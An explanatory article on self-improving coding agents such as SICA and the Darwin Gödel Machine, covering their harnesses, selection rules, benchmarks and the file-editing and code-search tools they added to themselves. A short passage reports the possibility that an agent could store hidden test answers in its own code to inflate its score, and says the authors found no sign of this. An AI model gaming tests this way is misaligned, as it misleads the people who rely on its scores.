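# The tools that self-improving coding agents added to themselves

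## Coding agents, harnesses and the loop that rewrites them

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work, such as looking for the cause of a bug, changing the code, running the tests and trying again if they fail. Most of the program is ordinary code that engineers wrote. In 2025 two research groups published agents that rewrite this code to become better coding agents, without changing the language model. The agents started with few tools and added more. Separate runs made much the same additions, including finer-grained file editors, code search and summaries of long histories, and human engineers had already built most of these into their own agents. How surprising this is depends on what the agents could do at the start, where the ideas for changes came from, and what a change had to do to be kept.

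### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text, so the software around it has to turn some of that text into actions and feed the results back. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes how this works in an agent called SICA. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments between a pair of tags, and generation stops at the closing tag. The software parses the text, looks up the tool, runs it and appends the result to what the model has read and written so far. The model continues from this longer text and may call another tool or submit an answer, which ends the run.

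Suppose the task is a report that a web library crashes on an empty username. The first tool call might list the project's folders, the next might open the file that handles logins, and a later one might write a corrected version and run the tests. If a test fails, the error message lands in the text and the model's next step can respond to it. Nobody scripts this order in advance. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, make that freedom part of their definition: a coding agent decides what information to get, what to change and how to check the effect. (They also point out that a fixed pipeline of finding the fault, repairing it and validating the repair can do competitively, so the freedom is not free of charge.)

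The harness is everything in this arrangement except the model. It includes the tools, the prompts (written instructions that tell the model about its task and tools), the control flow that starts and stops the model, and any memory carried from one step to the next. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer the word scaffold for the same thing in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports results on the benchmark of the same name, which tests work at the command line. GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, and 36.9% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better outside its maker's harness, scoring 70.7% in Terminus 2 and 67.1% in Google's Gemini CLI.

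### The loop

A harness is code, so a coding agent can try to improve its own harness when given the repository (the folder of source files) that contains it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, DGM, that does this repeatedly. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. Such proofs are not feasible for real software, so DGM tests each changed agent on a benchmark instead.

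Each round starts after the current agent has attempted a set of programming tasks and the system has logged the attempts. The system gives a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the agent's source code and the log of a task that the agent failed, along with the agent's attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results. The system then prompts o1 to summarise what went wrong, list possible improvements and pick one that would help with coding in general, not just with the failed task. o1 writes the proposal as a GitHub issue, the kind of short request that programmers file when they want a feature. The agent's next task is to resolve that issue by changing its own repository.

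A DGM agent only has to write one Python file to give its successor a new tool. The file contains two functions, `tool_info()`, which returns the tool's name, description and accepted arguments, and `tool_function()`, which runs the tool and returns text.

The system then tests the new agent on 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit a codebase. In the main DGM run, 51.3% of new agents could. The system discards the rest, since a broken agent can neither solve tasks nor modify itself. The remaining agents get 50 more tasks. In the experiments on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two so far gets another 140. Testing in stages saves money, because running 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The whole run of 80 rounds cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks.

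Because o1 sees the hidden tests, an agent could score well by storing the answers in its own code. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this. They also point to gains that carried over to other benchmarks, where stored answers could not help.

SICA diagnoses itself without a prompt from an outside model. In a run that Robeyns and colleagues print in full, the agent first calls a helper that compares earlier versions, looks at the problems on which they did best and worst, reads the project's documentation and returns a recommendation. A second helper writes the recommended feature and tests for it, then repairs the code until the tests pass. A third then checks the feature independently. These steps took a little over ten minutes.

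While a coding agent edits its own code, it is still running the old version. SICA's instructions therefore require a supervising model to step in if the agent tries to test a newly edited tool by calling the copy it is already running. The supervisor must tell the agent to launch the new version as a separate program or write a test script.

### Which version writes the next one

Both systems keep an archive of earlier versions with their results. They differ in how they choose from it.

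SICA always takes the version with the highest utility so far. That version becomes both the editor and the code to edit. The utility formula is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / 10 dollars)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 seconds))

where the score runs from 0 to 1. After 300 seconds the system cancels the attempt and halves its utility. An agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for 2 dollars gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825, and one that fails at the same price and speed gets 0.325. But half of the formula has nothing to do with being right. A quick failure (30 seconds, 50 cents) earns 0.46, which is not far below the 0.53 for a correct answer that took 290 seconds and 9 dollars. A tool that merely saves tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge, can therefore raise an agent's utility without solving a single extra problem. Anyone reading SICA's list of additions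 should bear this in mind.

SICA keeps outperformed versions in its archive, where they can serve as examples of what not to do, but it never uses a version as a parent while a better one exists.

DGM draws its parents by lot. Each version *i* gets a weight made of two factors, which depend on its benchmark score α (from 0 to 1) and on *n*, the number of working children it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

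A version's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Only agents with a perfect score are excluded. The left-hand factor rises steeply with the score, while the right-hand factor falls with each working child, which steers the search towards less explored versions. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

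The lottery lets the system return to changes that lower the score at first but can lead to something good later. A rule that always picks the leader would rarely do so. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making their own system always pick the best scorer, in imitation of SICA's approach. That version ended about ten percentage points lower on SWE-bench and eight lower on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. Robeyns and colleagues report a related problem with SICA. Early ideas heavily influenced later ones, and a poor early idea, such as focusing too much on caching open files, often made later work worse.

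### Who edits whom

Before these systems, there were agents that improved other agents. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a meta-agent, an agent that writes other agents. It works inside a framework of under 100 lines and writes only one function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer. The meta-agent reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea, codes it, and reviews it twice for novelty. The system then scores the design, with up to five rounds of repair if the code crashes, and adds it to the archive. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes the pattern in three steps: sample, evaluate, iterate.

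In ADAS, the meta-agent never changes. In its experiment on visual puzzles, GPT-4 wrote agents that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, and improvements in those agents did not make GPT-4 better at designing the next one. In DGM and SICA, the agent that takes the test also does the rewriting, so a better file editor should help with both. DGM's pseudocode for the normal system, where each parent modifies itself, differs by one symbol from its pseudocode for a control experiment where the starting agent modifies every parent.

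The share of new versions that still work gives some evidence of whether the agent gets better at rewriting itself. This share was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the unchanged starting agent did all the editing. However, it was also 32.5% when the agent edited itself but only the latest version was kept. Self-editing alone therefore does not explain the higher share, which seems to require the archive of earlier versions as well.

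DGM is also only partly "self-improving", which makes it more similar to ADAS than the labels suggest. The agent can rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but it cannot change the selection rule or the archive. The ideas come from another company's model, which responds to a prompt written by humans.

This kind of self-improvement differs from two similar activities. An agent that repairs a program or searches for a faster algorithm changes the program but not itself, and Zhou and colleagues use this difference to separate such agents from self-improving ones. Other agents, such as Live-SWE-agent, write small tools for themselves during a task. Those tools help with the task at hand, but there is no cycle of scoring whole versions of the agent.

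### What the agents started with

Zhang and colleagues kept their starting agent deliberately plain. It has two tools.

The bash tool runs commands in a Linux shell that keeps its state between calls. The agent has no internet access but can install common packages from a local mirror. The other tool is a file editor with three commands. `view` shows a whole file with line numbers, or lists a folder two levels deep. `create` makes a new file and fails if the file already exists. `edit` replaces the entire contents of a file with new text. The tool's description states that it can't view or edit part of a file. To change one line of a thousand-line file, the model has to write out all thousand lines again, and a mistake in any of the other 999 can introduce a bug.

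The agent could use the shell to look at part of a file. The bash tool's description includes a command for this, `sed -n 10,25p`, which prints lines 10 to 25. The agent could also search text and run the project's tests from the shell, and the task prompt specifies which testing framework the project uses. Many of DGM's later additions gave the model a more convenient or more reliable way to do something it could already do.

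SICA's starting agent is much richer, and Robeyns and colleagues call it sophisticated. Its basic tools open a file into the model's context, close a file, overwrite a file, run a shell command and do arithmetic. Other tools submit an answer, return a result or exit early, and one extracts statistics from the archive. Like DGM's, SICA's starting agent can edit part of a file only through the shell.

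The main agent also has sub-agents for coding, general problem solving and reasoning, which it calls much as it calls a tool. It is instructed to delegate substantial work to them. Sub-agents also save space in the caller's context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. This matters because rewriting the harness can take an hour. When a sub-agent finishes, only its answer goes back to the caller, and the rest of its text is discarded.

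The last component is the overseer, a language model that runs alongside the agent. Every 30 seconds by default, it reads a condensed record of the agents' actions and judges whether any of them is stuck repeating itself or has strayed from the task. It can send the agent a note and, if notes do not help, cancel the agent and tell the caller why.

So when SICA and DGM later add the same thing, they do so from different starting points. But their additions are less independent than they would be with different models, because both systems relied mainly on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which one paper labels "New" and the other "v2". SICA's reasoning sub-agent used OpenAI's o3-mini, as did DGM's agents on the Polyglot test.

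### The benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code as it stood at the time, but not the tests, which check that the fix works and that nothing else broke. SICA was tested on 50 of these tasks, chosen at random. DGM's first 60 tasks all come from two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx.

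Both systems ended up solving around half of their SWE-bench tasks, which was a respectable result in 2025. By February 2026, the best score on the full benchmark was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In June, Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to the blog Agentpedia.

Scores that high are hard to interpret. OpenAI had experts review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Most of the flaws were tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. Memorization is one explanation, since all the leading models OpenAI tested could recite details of some tasks or their solutions, which must have been in their training data. OpenAI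 has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which Fable 5 reached 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

The Polyglot benchmark comes from the developer of Aider, a hand-designed coding agent. Its tasks span C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and most require writing a solution from scratch in a single file. The public leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt, without that feedback, so their scores look worse than they should when compared with the leaderboard's.

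SICA was tested on 50 questions from LiveCodeBench, which resembles competitive programming. The problems are short and self-contained, and they are difficult because of the reasoning they require rather than the need to navigate a large project.

Terminal-Bench is a collection of handmade command-line tasks, from configuring networks to analysing data. Each task has its own isolated environment, a human-verified solution and tests. GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI reached 87.4% on version 2.1, now archived, in September 2026. The maintainers have since started revising the benchmark continuously, and they remove a task once every current model solves it five times out of five. The best entry that Snorkel AI lists for version 4.1 is Copilot Fusion, at 71.2%.

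Developers have also moved on to harder tests. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of its November 2026 model, lists two newer coding benchmarks first in its results table, FrontierCode 2.0 (49.1%) and FrontierSWE v2 (69.9%).

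## What counts as an invention and what counts as convergence

DGM's best agent on SWE-bench finished the run with the same two tools it started with, a shell and a file editor. Apart from tests, every change that led to that agent modified an existing file. This followed the diagnosis prompt, which told o1 to prefer modifying a tool over proposing a new one. A count of new tools would therefore be zero for DGM.

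Counting lines of code works no better. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) plots the length of a harness after each round, which shows growth. But DGM's text-replacement function takes about 20 lines, while a later change that only reports test results in more detail takes over 100.

The capability is a better unit. A capability is something the harness itself offers or does: a tool, an option on a tool, or a step that runs without the model calling it. An invention is a working capability that neither the starting agent nor any earlier version in the same lineage had, where a lineage is the chain of versions that leads to one agent. If capabilities included everything the model could already do through the shell, hardly any addition would be new. The definition is still broad enough that even viewing a range of lines counts as an invention in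 DGM.

Lists of updates also contain changes of other kinds:

- A repair makes an existing capability do what its author meant it to do.
- A tuning change makes an existing capability cheaper, faster, more reliable or more detailed.
- A prompt instruction asks the model to behave differently. The model can ignore it, whereas code in the harness runs regardless.
- A connection puts to use code that was already in the repository.

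*BOXBOX* (2026), which describes a self-improving harness for long performance-optimisation jobs, includes several kinds of update. One is a prompt instruction to measure the old and new versions alternately when a gain is close to the noise. Another makes the command tool keep polling by itself, so that the model spends fewer turns waiting (tuning). A third replaces an error on shell exit (a repair).

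Whether a feature counts as an invention depends as much on the starting agent as on the change. In *Self-Harness* (2026), edits made for the model GLM-5 let changes to the environment persist from one shell command to the next. DGM's shell kept its state from the beginning, so the same feature was not new there.

Under this definition, an invention doesn't have to help. Zhou and colleagues use a stricter test for self-evolving agents, in which reusing the update must improve later work and a comparison with the agent before the update must support this. That is a sensible test for improvement, but it would make the list of inventions depend on noisy scores. The file editor SICA gained in its first update was new, even though the agent's SWE-bench score slipped from 17% to 14%. In some systems, a change's survival isn't even indirect evidence that it helps. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement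 for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that combines mechanisms from several exploratory versions without testing any of them on downstream tasks.

### The changes, one by one

SICA's published record lists the updates from a single run in order, one per round, while DGM's lists include only the ancestors of the best agent. Each SICA round starts from the best version so far, so later versions don't inherit an update that lowered the utility, and the final agent may not contain all 14 updates. DGM's 80 rounds on SWE-bench produced about 41 working agents, but the best agent's lineage has only six steps, so a feature missing from those steps may well have existed on another branch.

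Robeyns and colleagues describe each SICA update in a sentence or two, so the last column below rests on those descriptions.

| | SICA update | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smart Editor | Chooses an editing method to suit the edit | Invention |
| 2 | Quick Overwrite Tool | Overwrites whole files with fewer tokens | Tuning |
| 3 | Diff-Enhanced Smart Editor | Adds a choice of diff-based methods and improves pattern-based editing | Tuning |
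| 4 | Simplified DiffVerifier Tests | Makes some of the agent's own tests easier to maintain | Upkeep |
| 5 | Code Context Summarizer | Extracts relevant code with the search program ripgrep | Invention |
| 6 | SmartEditor Input Normalizer | Standardises what goes into the editor | Tuning |
| 7 | Enhanced File Edit Verification | Tracks the state of files during editing | Unclear |
| 8 | Minimal Diff Output Optimization | Shows less text around each change | Tuning |
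| 9 | AST Symbol Locator | Finds definitions from the parsed structure of the code | Invention |
| 10 | Optimized File Edit Routing | Detects the type of task and routes editing tasks accordingly | Unclear |
| 11 | Enhanced File Size Optimization | Applies a 100 KB threshold for large files | Tuning |
| 12 | Hybrid Symbol Locator | Finds candidates by text search, then checks them by parsing | Tuning |
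| 13 | Context-Sensitive Diff Minimization | Trims diffs according to the structure of the code | Tuning |
| 14 | Optimized AST Parsing | Parses only the relevant parts of a file | Tuning |

Of the 14 updates, ten concern file editing and four concern finding code. Only three of the 14 are clearly inventions. Update 7 might be a new kind of check or an extension of the verifier whose tests update 4 simplified. Update 10 might be a new step in the control flow or a better arrangement of existing steps.

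The list is not a full inventory of SICA's tools either. Scores exist for a fifteenth round, which has no entry. The printed examples of SICA at work also show a tool called `start_lsp_server`, which appears neither among the 14 updates nor in the description of the starting agent. (A language server is the program that lets a code editor jump to a definition.)

For DGM, Zhang and colleagues print the code itself.

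| Run | Step | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1 | Rejects a patch that is empty or touches only tests, and allows up to three attempts | Invention |
| SWE-bench | 2 | Lets the editor show a range of lines | Invention |
| SWE-bench | 3 | Replaces one exact piece of text instead of the whole file | Invention |
| SWE-bench | 4 | Summarises older history when it no longer fits the context window | Invention |
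| SWE-bench | 5 | Collects up to three candidate patches, tests them and ranks them | Invention and connection |
| SWE-bench | 6 | Shows the model its earlier patches and their test results | Invention |
| Polyglot | 1 | Makes up to three attempts, each informed by earlier test results | Invention and connection |
| Polyglot | 2 | Adds line ranges, text replacement, insertion and undo to the editor | Invention |
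| Polyglot | 3 | Changes where inserted text goes | Repair |
| Polyglot | 4 | Extracts test names and error messages from test output | Tuning |

Eight of these ten changes add a capability, compared with three to five of SICA's 14. But DGM's list includes only changes from a winning lineage, which should contain fewer minor adjustments than SICA's complete record, so the difference doesn't make DGM the more inventive system.

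In the SWE-bench run, the agents wrote 13 test functions for the first three steps and none for the last three, so it is easier to judge whether the earlier additions worked.

The one repair only replaced one defensible convention with another, and it removed a small capability. In the second Polyglot step, a request to insert text at line 5 puts the text before the existing line 5. In the third step, the same request puts it after that line. The new code still refuses line 0, so the command can no longer insert text above the first line of a non-empty file.

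### The ranking function that DGM did not write

Step 5 of the SWE-bench lineage is hard to classify under these definitions. It runs tests on each candidate patch and calls a function named `score_tie_breaker` to choose between them. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues list this among the workflow improvements DGM made, describing it as making several attempts at a task and having another model evaluate the solutions and select the best.

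The printed code supports giving the agent less credit. A diff shows the lines removed and added, along with a few unchanged lines around each change for orientation. In the first diff of the lineage, one unchanged line imports `score_tie_breaker` together with `get_report_score`, which supplies the test score, so both names were in the file before the first change.

The test routine has the same origin. Step 5 calls `get_regression_tests` and `run_regression_tests`, which find and run tests of behaviour that worked before, but neither step 5 nor any other step defines them. Git, the version-control program that produced these diffs, labels every version of a file with a code computed from its contents. `coding_agent.py` has the same label after step 1 as before step 5, so no step in between can have added the routines.

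That leaves the starting agent, which people wrote, as their source. In the project's public repository README, Zhang and colleagues call `coding_agent.py` the main implementation of the initial coding agent.

The starting agent's main routine didn't use these functions. It sent the task to the model once and stopped. Step 1 added a loop of attempts, with the repository reset between them. In step 5 the agent wrote code that gathers candidate patches, runs each through the tests and applies the chosen one. No earlier version could generate several candidates and choose one, so this capability counts as an invention. The judge and the tests behind it count as a connection, since those functions already existed. o1 reads the agent's source code before it proposes a change, so its input included the names of the unused functions.

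The Polyglot run has a milder version of this. Its first step runs the project's tests after every attempt, using a table already in the file, `TEST_COMMANDS`, that lists the test commands for each programming language. The agent wrote the loop and the code that counts passes and failures, but it didn't have to work out how to test a Rust project.

Step 4 on SWE-bench is closer to a pure invention, though people had left a place for it in the starting code. That code already recognised the error that a provider returns when the input is too long, under a comment about hitting the context limit, but its only response was `pass`, which does nothing in Python. The agent replaced `pass` with code that summarises the history.

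### Three grades of convergence

Two additions can match in need (what they are for), mechanism (how they work) or interface (how the model calls them). Each kind of match is less likely to happen by accident than the one before.

Two SWE-bench agents in DGM's own archive, numbered 6 and 24, met the same need for finer-grained editing in different ways. Agent 6 kept the old `edit` command and gained parameters for the type of edit and a list of actions, such as deleting line 2 or inserting text at line 3. Agent 24 replaced `edit` with `str_replace`, which swaps one exact piece of text for another. Agent 6 solved 23.3% of its tasks and agent 24 solved 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to show how much the implementation matters, but the agents probably differed in more than their editors. Agent 24's change looks like step 3 of the winning lineage. If it is, agent 24 had also inherited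 the patch check and line-range viewing.

DGM's history summary and the context compaction in *BOXBOX* use matching mechanisms. Both shorten the record of a long job so that the model can continue. DGM does this when the provider rejects the input as too long, while the harness in *BOXBOX* does it based on the number of messages.

The two DGM runs produced editors with nearly the same interface. On both benchmarks, the winning agent's editor has a `view_range` option and a `str_replace` command with the arguments `old_str` and `new_str`, and it won't replace text that occurs more than once. The SWE-bench editor accepts −1 to mean the end of the file, and the Polyglot editor keeps the old `edit` command, but a model used to one editor could use the other with almost no adjustment.

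An interface match is better evidence of a common source than of agents independently finding the right tool. Two engineers who are tired of rewriting whole files might each think of replacing a piece of text, but they are much less likely to both call the arguments `old_str` and `new_str`. For DGM, Zhang and colleagues print one such source, a feature suggestion that includes the `str_replace` command, both argument names, and an instruction to write nothing if the old text isn't unique, so the agent that wrote the code did not have to choose the interface. (The suggestion is under the heading for agent 6, but it fits agent 24's code, and the other suggestion fits agent 6's, so the headings seem to be swapped.)

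### The runs side by side

The table sorts the changes into five families. Numbers refer to the lists above, and one change can belong to more than one family.

| Family | SICA | DGM, SWE-bench | DGM, Polyglot | *Self-Harness* | *BOXBOX* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing | 1–4, 6–8, 10, 11, 13 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Recovery from failed edits | – |
| Finding code | 5, 9, 12, 14 | – | – | – | – |
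| Tests and checks | 7, perhaps | 1, 5 | 1, 4 | Encouragement to move on to testing | Alternating measurements |
| Several attempts | – | 1, 5, 6 | 1 | – | – |
| Limited context | 8, 13 | 4 | – | – | Compaction by message count |

The dashes in the last two columns mean little, since both works describe only some of their changes, but those in the first three columns are more informative. SICA and DGM overlap clearly in file editing and more loosely in saving context, where SICA trimmed the diffs it showed the model and DGM summarised the conversation. Their editors meet the same need but work in only partly similar ways, since SICA's use diffs and line ranges while DGM's use exact text. SICA alone added tools for finding code, and only DGM added repeated attempts, in both of its runs.

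SICA's scoring explains its narrow range. Besides SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, Robeyns and colleagues scored it on two custom benchmarks. In one, the agent has to reproduce a real edit to a file, and in the other, it has to find where a function or other named item is defined. All ten editing updates are relevant to the first benchmark, and the four search updates to the second.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) makes a broader claim of convergence, reporting that automated optimisers "repeatedly invent five concrete families of runtime mechanisms" across coding, terminal, web, graphical-interface and robotics benchmarks. One recurring mechanism stops an agent from finishing before it has verified its work. DGM's first SWE-bench step does something similar but cruder, sending the agent back when the patch is empty or changes only tests. The paper also describes harnesses that "incorporate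 or tune" context compaction, which is a more modest description than invention and a more accurate one for systems that start with some form of compaction.

A feature's repeated appearance is weaker evidence of convergence when the runs are connected. Agents on different branches of one DGM archive share ancestors. The newer *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also shares evidence directly between branches, modifying an agent by using the record of how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. If two of its lineages end up with the same feature, one may have gotten it from the other.

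Separate runs of one system avoid that problem, even if they share a model and a starting agent. Zhang and colleagues ran DGM three times on Polyglot and got similar scores, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But agents can reach similar scores with different tools, and the paper shows the changes from only one Polyglot lineage.

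## File editors: partial views, string replacement and diffs

File editing is the only tool family in which SICA's run and both DGM runs clearly added something, probably because both systems started with an editor that could only overwrite whole files. Live-SWE-agent has also written itself an editor. The new editors differ in how they find the place to change and in what they do when the model gets that place wrong, and most of their strengths and bugs are in these two areas.

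### What it costs to overwrite a file

Suppose an agent has to change three lines in a 2,000-line file. The table shows how much the model has to write under four methods. The figures are illustrative and assume 10 tokens per line, plus 20 for the command, the file path and any line numbers.

| Method | What the model writes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the file | All 2,000 lines | 20,020 |
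| Line-number edit | The three new lines | 50 |
| String replacement | The three old lines and the three new ones | 80 |
| Diff patch | The three old lines, the three new ones and six unchanged lines around them | 140 |

A model that writes 80 tokens per second needs a little over four minutes to overwrite this file. SICA cancels an attempt after five minutes, so one such edit would use most of that time. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that this time limit lowered SICA's early scores, and they attribute much of the initial improvement to faster file editing and lower costs.

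Overwriting a file also risks damaging the lines that were meant to stay the same. If a model copies each line correctly 99.99% of the time, a hypothetical rate, the chance that it copies all 1,997 unchanged lines correctly is 0.9999^1997, or about 82%. Nearly one edit in five would damage code unrelated to the task. At any error rate above zero, the risk grows with the length of the file.

Rewriting a whole file is less risky when the file is short. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher Can Bölük (_can1357, 2026) cites the company Cursor's finding that whole-file rewrites beat Aider-style diffs for files under 400 lines. Most Polyglot tasks require a new solution in a single file, and DGM's Polyglot agent kept the whole-file `edit` command alongside its finer ones. The SWE-bench agent dropped `edit`, and its `create` command fails if the file already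 exists, so it can only rewrite a whole file through the shell.

### Seeing part of a file

When a model viewed a file, DGM's starting editor printed all of it, which in the example above adds another 20,000 tokens to the context window. Step 2 of the SWE-bench lineage added the `view_range` option, which takes a first and a last line. The code collects only the lines in that range and passes the starting number to the function that prints them, so line 401 is still numbered 401. Viewing lines 380 to 430 would use about 510 tokens.

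The Polyglot editor appears to offer the same option but handles two cases differently. In the SWE-bench editor, an end value of −1 means "to the end of the file". The Polyglot code has no rule for −1 and passes it straight to Python, where it means "up to, but not including, the last line", so the model receives the file without its last line and gets no error. If a range runs past the end of the file, the SWE-bench editor shows the lines that exist, while the Polyglot editor returns an error.

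People had built partial views for models a year earlier. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a hand-designed set of commands for viewing, searching and editing code, based on the theory that language models need different software from humans. Its file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a given line.

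Yang and colleagues also varied the size of this window. With GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks, the agent solved 18.0% with the 100-line window, 14.3% with a 30-line window and 12.7% when it saw whole files. It did worst with whole files even though they include all the text a window would show. DGM's `view_range` has no fixed size, so the model has to choose a sensible range itself, and nothing stops it from choosing a bad one.

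### Naming the place to change

SWE-agent's editor locates a change by line number. The command takes a start line, an end line and the new text, so `edit 404:407` replaces four lines. This method uses the fewest tokens of those in the table above, but the line numbers are only right for the version of the file the model last saw. If an earlier edit added two lines near the top, the code from line 404 is now at line 406, and the same command overwrites the wrong lines without raising an error. SWE-agent reduces this risk by showing the updated part of the file after every edit.

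DGM's string replacement, step 3 of the SWE-bench lineage, locates a change by its text. The function works as follows:

1. It reads the file and counts how often `old_str` occurs.
2. If the count is zero, it returns an error and leaves the file alone.
3. If the count is two or more, it returns an error that includes the count, and again leaves the file alone.
4. If the count is exactly one, it swaps in `new_str` and saves the file.

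String replacement uses the old text to locate the edit and to check that the code is still there. If the code has changed since the model read it, the old text is probably gone, and the edit fails instead of doing damage. However, the model has to reproduce the old text exactly, including the indentation. If a line such as `return None` occurs nine times in a file, the model has to include neighbouring lines until the match is unique. Removing a 200-line function also means writing out all 200 lines, while a line-number edit would need only two numbers.

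All of these editing methods existed before 2025. Aider used blocks that pair search text with its replacement, and Anthropic had published an editor tool with the same commands.

Diff patches come from version control. In a unified diff, the format that Git prints, each group of changes starts with a header such as `@@ -401,9 +401,10 @@`. This header means that nine lines starting at line 401 of the old file become ten lines starting at line 401 of the new one. Below the header, a minus sign marks each removed line and a plus sign marks each added one. One patch can change many places in a file, but the model has to get the line numbers and counts right.

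### Which formats models get right

Models are bad at this kind of counting. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, separately on each of several edit formats. They measured how many editing tasks it solved on the first attempt, averaged over five sets of tasks.

| Format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Whole new code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff, changed lines only | 14.1% |
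| Unified diff with three unchanged lines on each side | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the original code | 37.7% |
| Diff located by its text, with at least three unchanged lines | 54.4% |
| Rewrites of whole functions, located by their text | 57.3% |

Printing the line numbers next to the code barely helped. Dropping the numbers and locating the change by text recovered most of the loss, and having the model rewrite complete functions recovered the rest. Cheng and colleagues think that small fragments of code are unnatural for a model that has mostly read whole programs.

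*SWE-Tester* (2026), a project that trains models to write tests for reported bugs, uses search and replace because models struggle with precise line numbers. It also rejects formats that can only insert or replace functions, since these can't touch imports or global constants. (The function format in the table avoids that limit by treating stretches of code outside functions as blocks of their own.)

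*Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tests the formats without relying on a model's accuracy. The experiment took 97 edits whose correct result was known, expressed each one in several formats and applied it. All 97 unified diffs worked. Search and replace failed 11 times, always because the search text occurred in more than one place. The diffs took 43% more tokens in total. Together with the results from Cheng and colleagues, this means that unified diffs describe changes reliably, but models have trouble writing them. The 11 failures probably overstate the problem for an agent, which can read the error and try again with a longer search text.

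Larger and newer models have also had trouble with patches. _can1357 planted small bugs in files from React, a JavaScript library, and had 16 models fix them with three different editing tools. The test had 180 tasks, each run three times. The tools used the patch format from OpenAI's Codex, string replacement, and a new method called hashline. Hashline gives each line a tag made of its number and a short code computed from its content, such as `2:f1`. To change a line, the model repeats the tag instead of the old text. If the line has changed since the model read it, the code no longer matches and the tool rejects the edit.

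The patch format performed worst for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time, and Grok Code Fast 1 went from solving 6.7% of the tasks to 68.3% when it no longer had to write patches. Hashline matched or beat string replacement for most models, though the person who ran the test also invented Hashline.

A smaller test didn't reproduce that last result. In *Hashline vs Replace*, nwyin tried three models on 20 tasks each in Python, TypeScript and Rust. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and language, string replacement solved 79% of the tasks and hashline 76%. The gap was much wider in Python, at 83% to 68%. Each combination has only 20 tasks, so one task changes its score by five points. The React test gave models feedback from a language server, which nwyin thinks may have influenced the result. Neither test settles which of the two methods is better, and nwyin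 didn't test patches.

The 20 failed replacements that nwyin examined are more useful for judging DGM's editor. In about 11, the model had made up text that wasn't in the file. In about eight, it had included line numbers in the text to be replaced, presumably copied from the file view. Only one failed because of stray spaces. DGM's editor also prints a number in front of every line, so a model can make the same copying mistake there.

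How much the format matters depends on the model. _can1357 cites tests by Aider's developer in which changing only the format raised a GPT-4 model's score from 26% to 59%, while GPT-3.5 reached only 19% with the better format because it couldn't reliably write valid diffs. In nwyin's test, the gap between the best and worst model was larger than the gap between the two formats.

### SICA's Smart Editor

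SICA's first update, the Smart Editor, could use more than one editing method. Robeyns and colleagues describe the resulting tools as based on diffs and ranges, but they don't explain how the editor selects a method.

Cheng and colleagues tested one simple rule of this kind. For each training example, they trained the model on either the whole new code or the diff, whichever had fewer tokens. The model learned to choose between the formats. With two of their diff formats, this cut cost and waiting time by more than 30% on long code, and the 7B model solved about as many tasks as it did when it always wrote the whole code (57.6% and 58.0%, against 57.1%). A 14B model scored slightly lower when it chose between formats than when it always used the diff. The benefit of an editor that chooses is therefore mostly lower cost, which is part of SICA's utility formula.

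Two later updates tried to make the Smart Editor more reliable. Update 6 added an input normaliser. Normalisers usually even out differences in spacing or line endings, so that a match doesn't fail over something nobody can see. If SICA's does the same, nwyin's results give some reason for doubt. That test harness also tolerated differences in spacing, and in 134 attempted edits, this tolerance never made a difference. The models either reproduced the old text exactly or got it badly wrong. (They were newer than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SICA, which may have made more small slips.)

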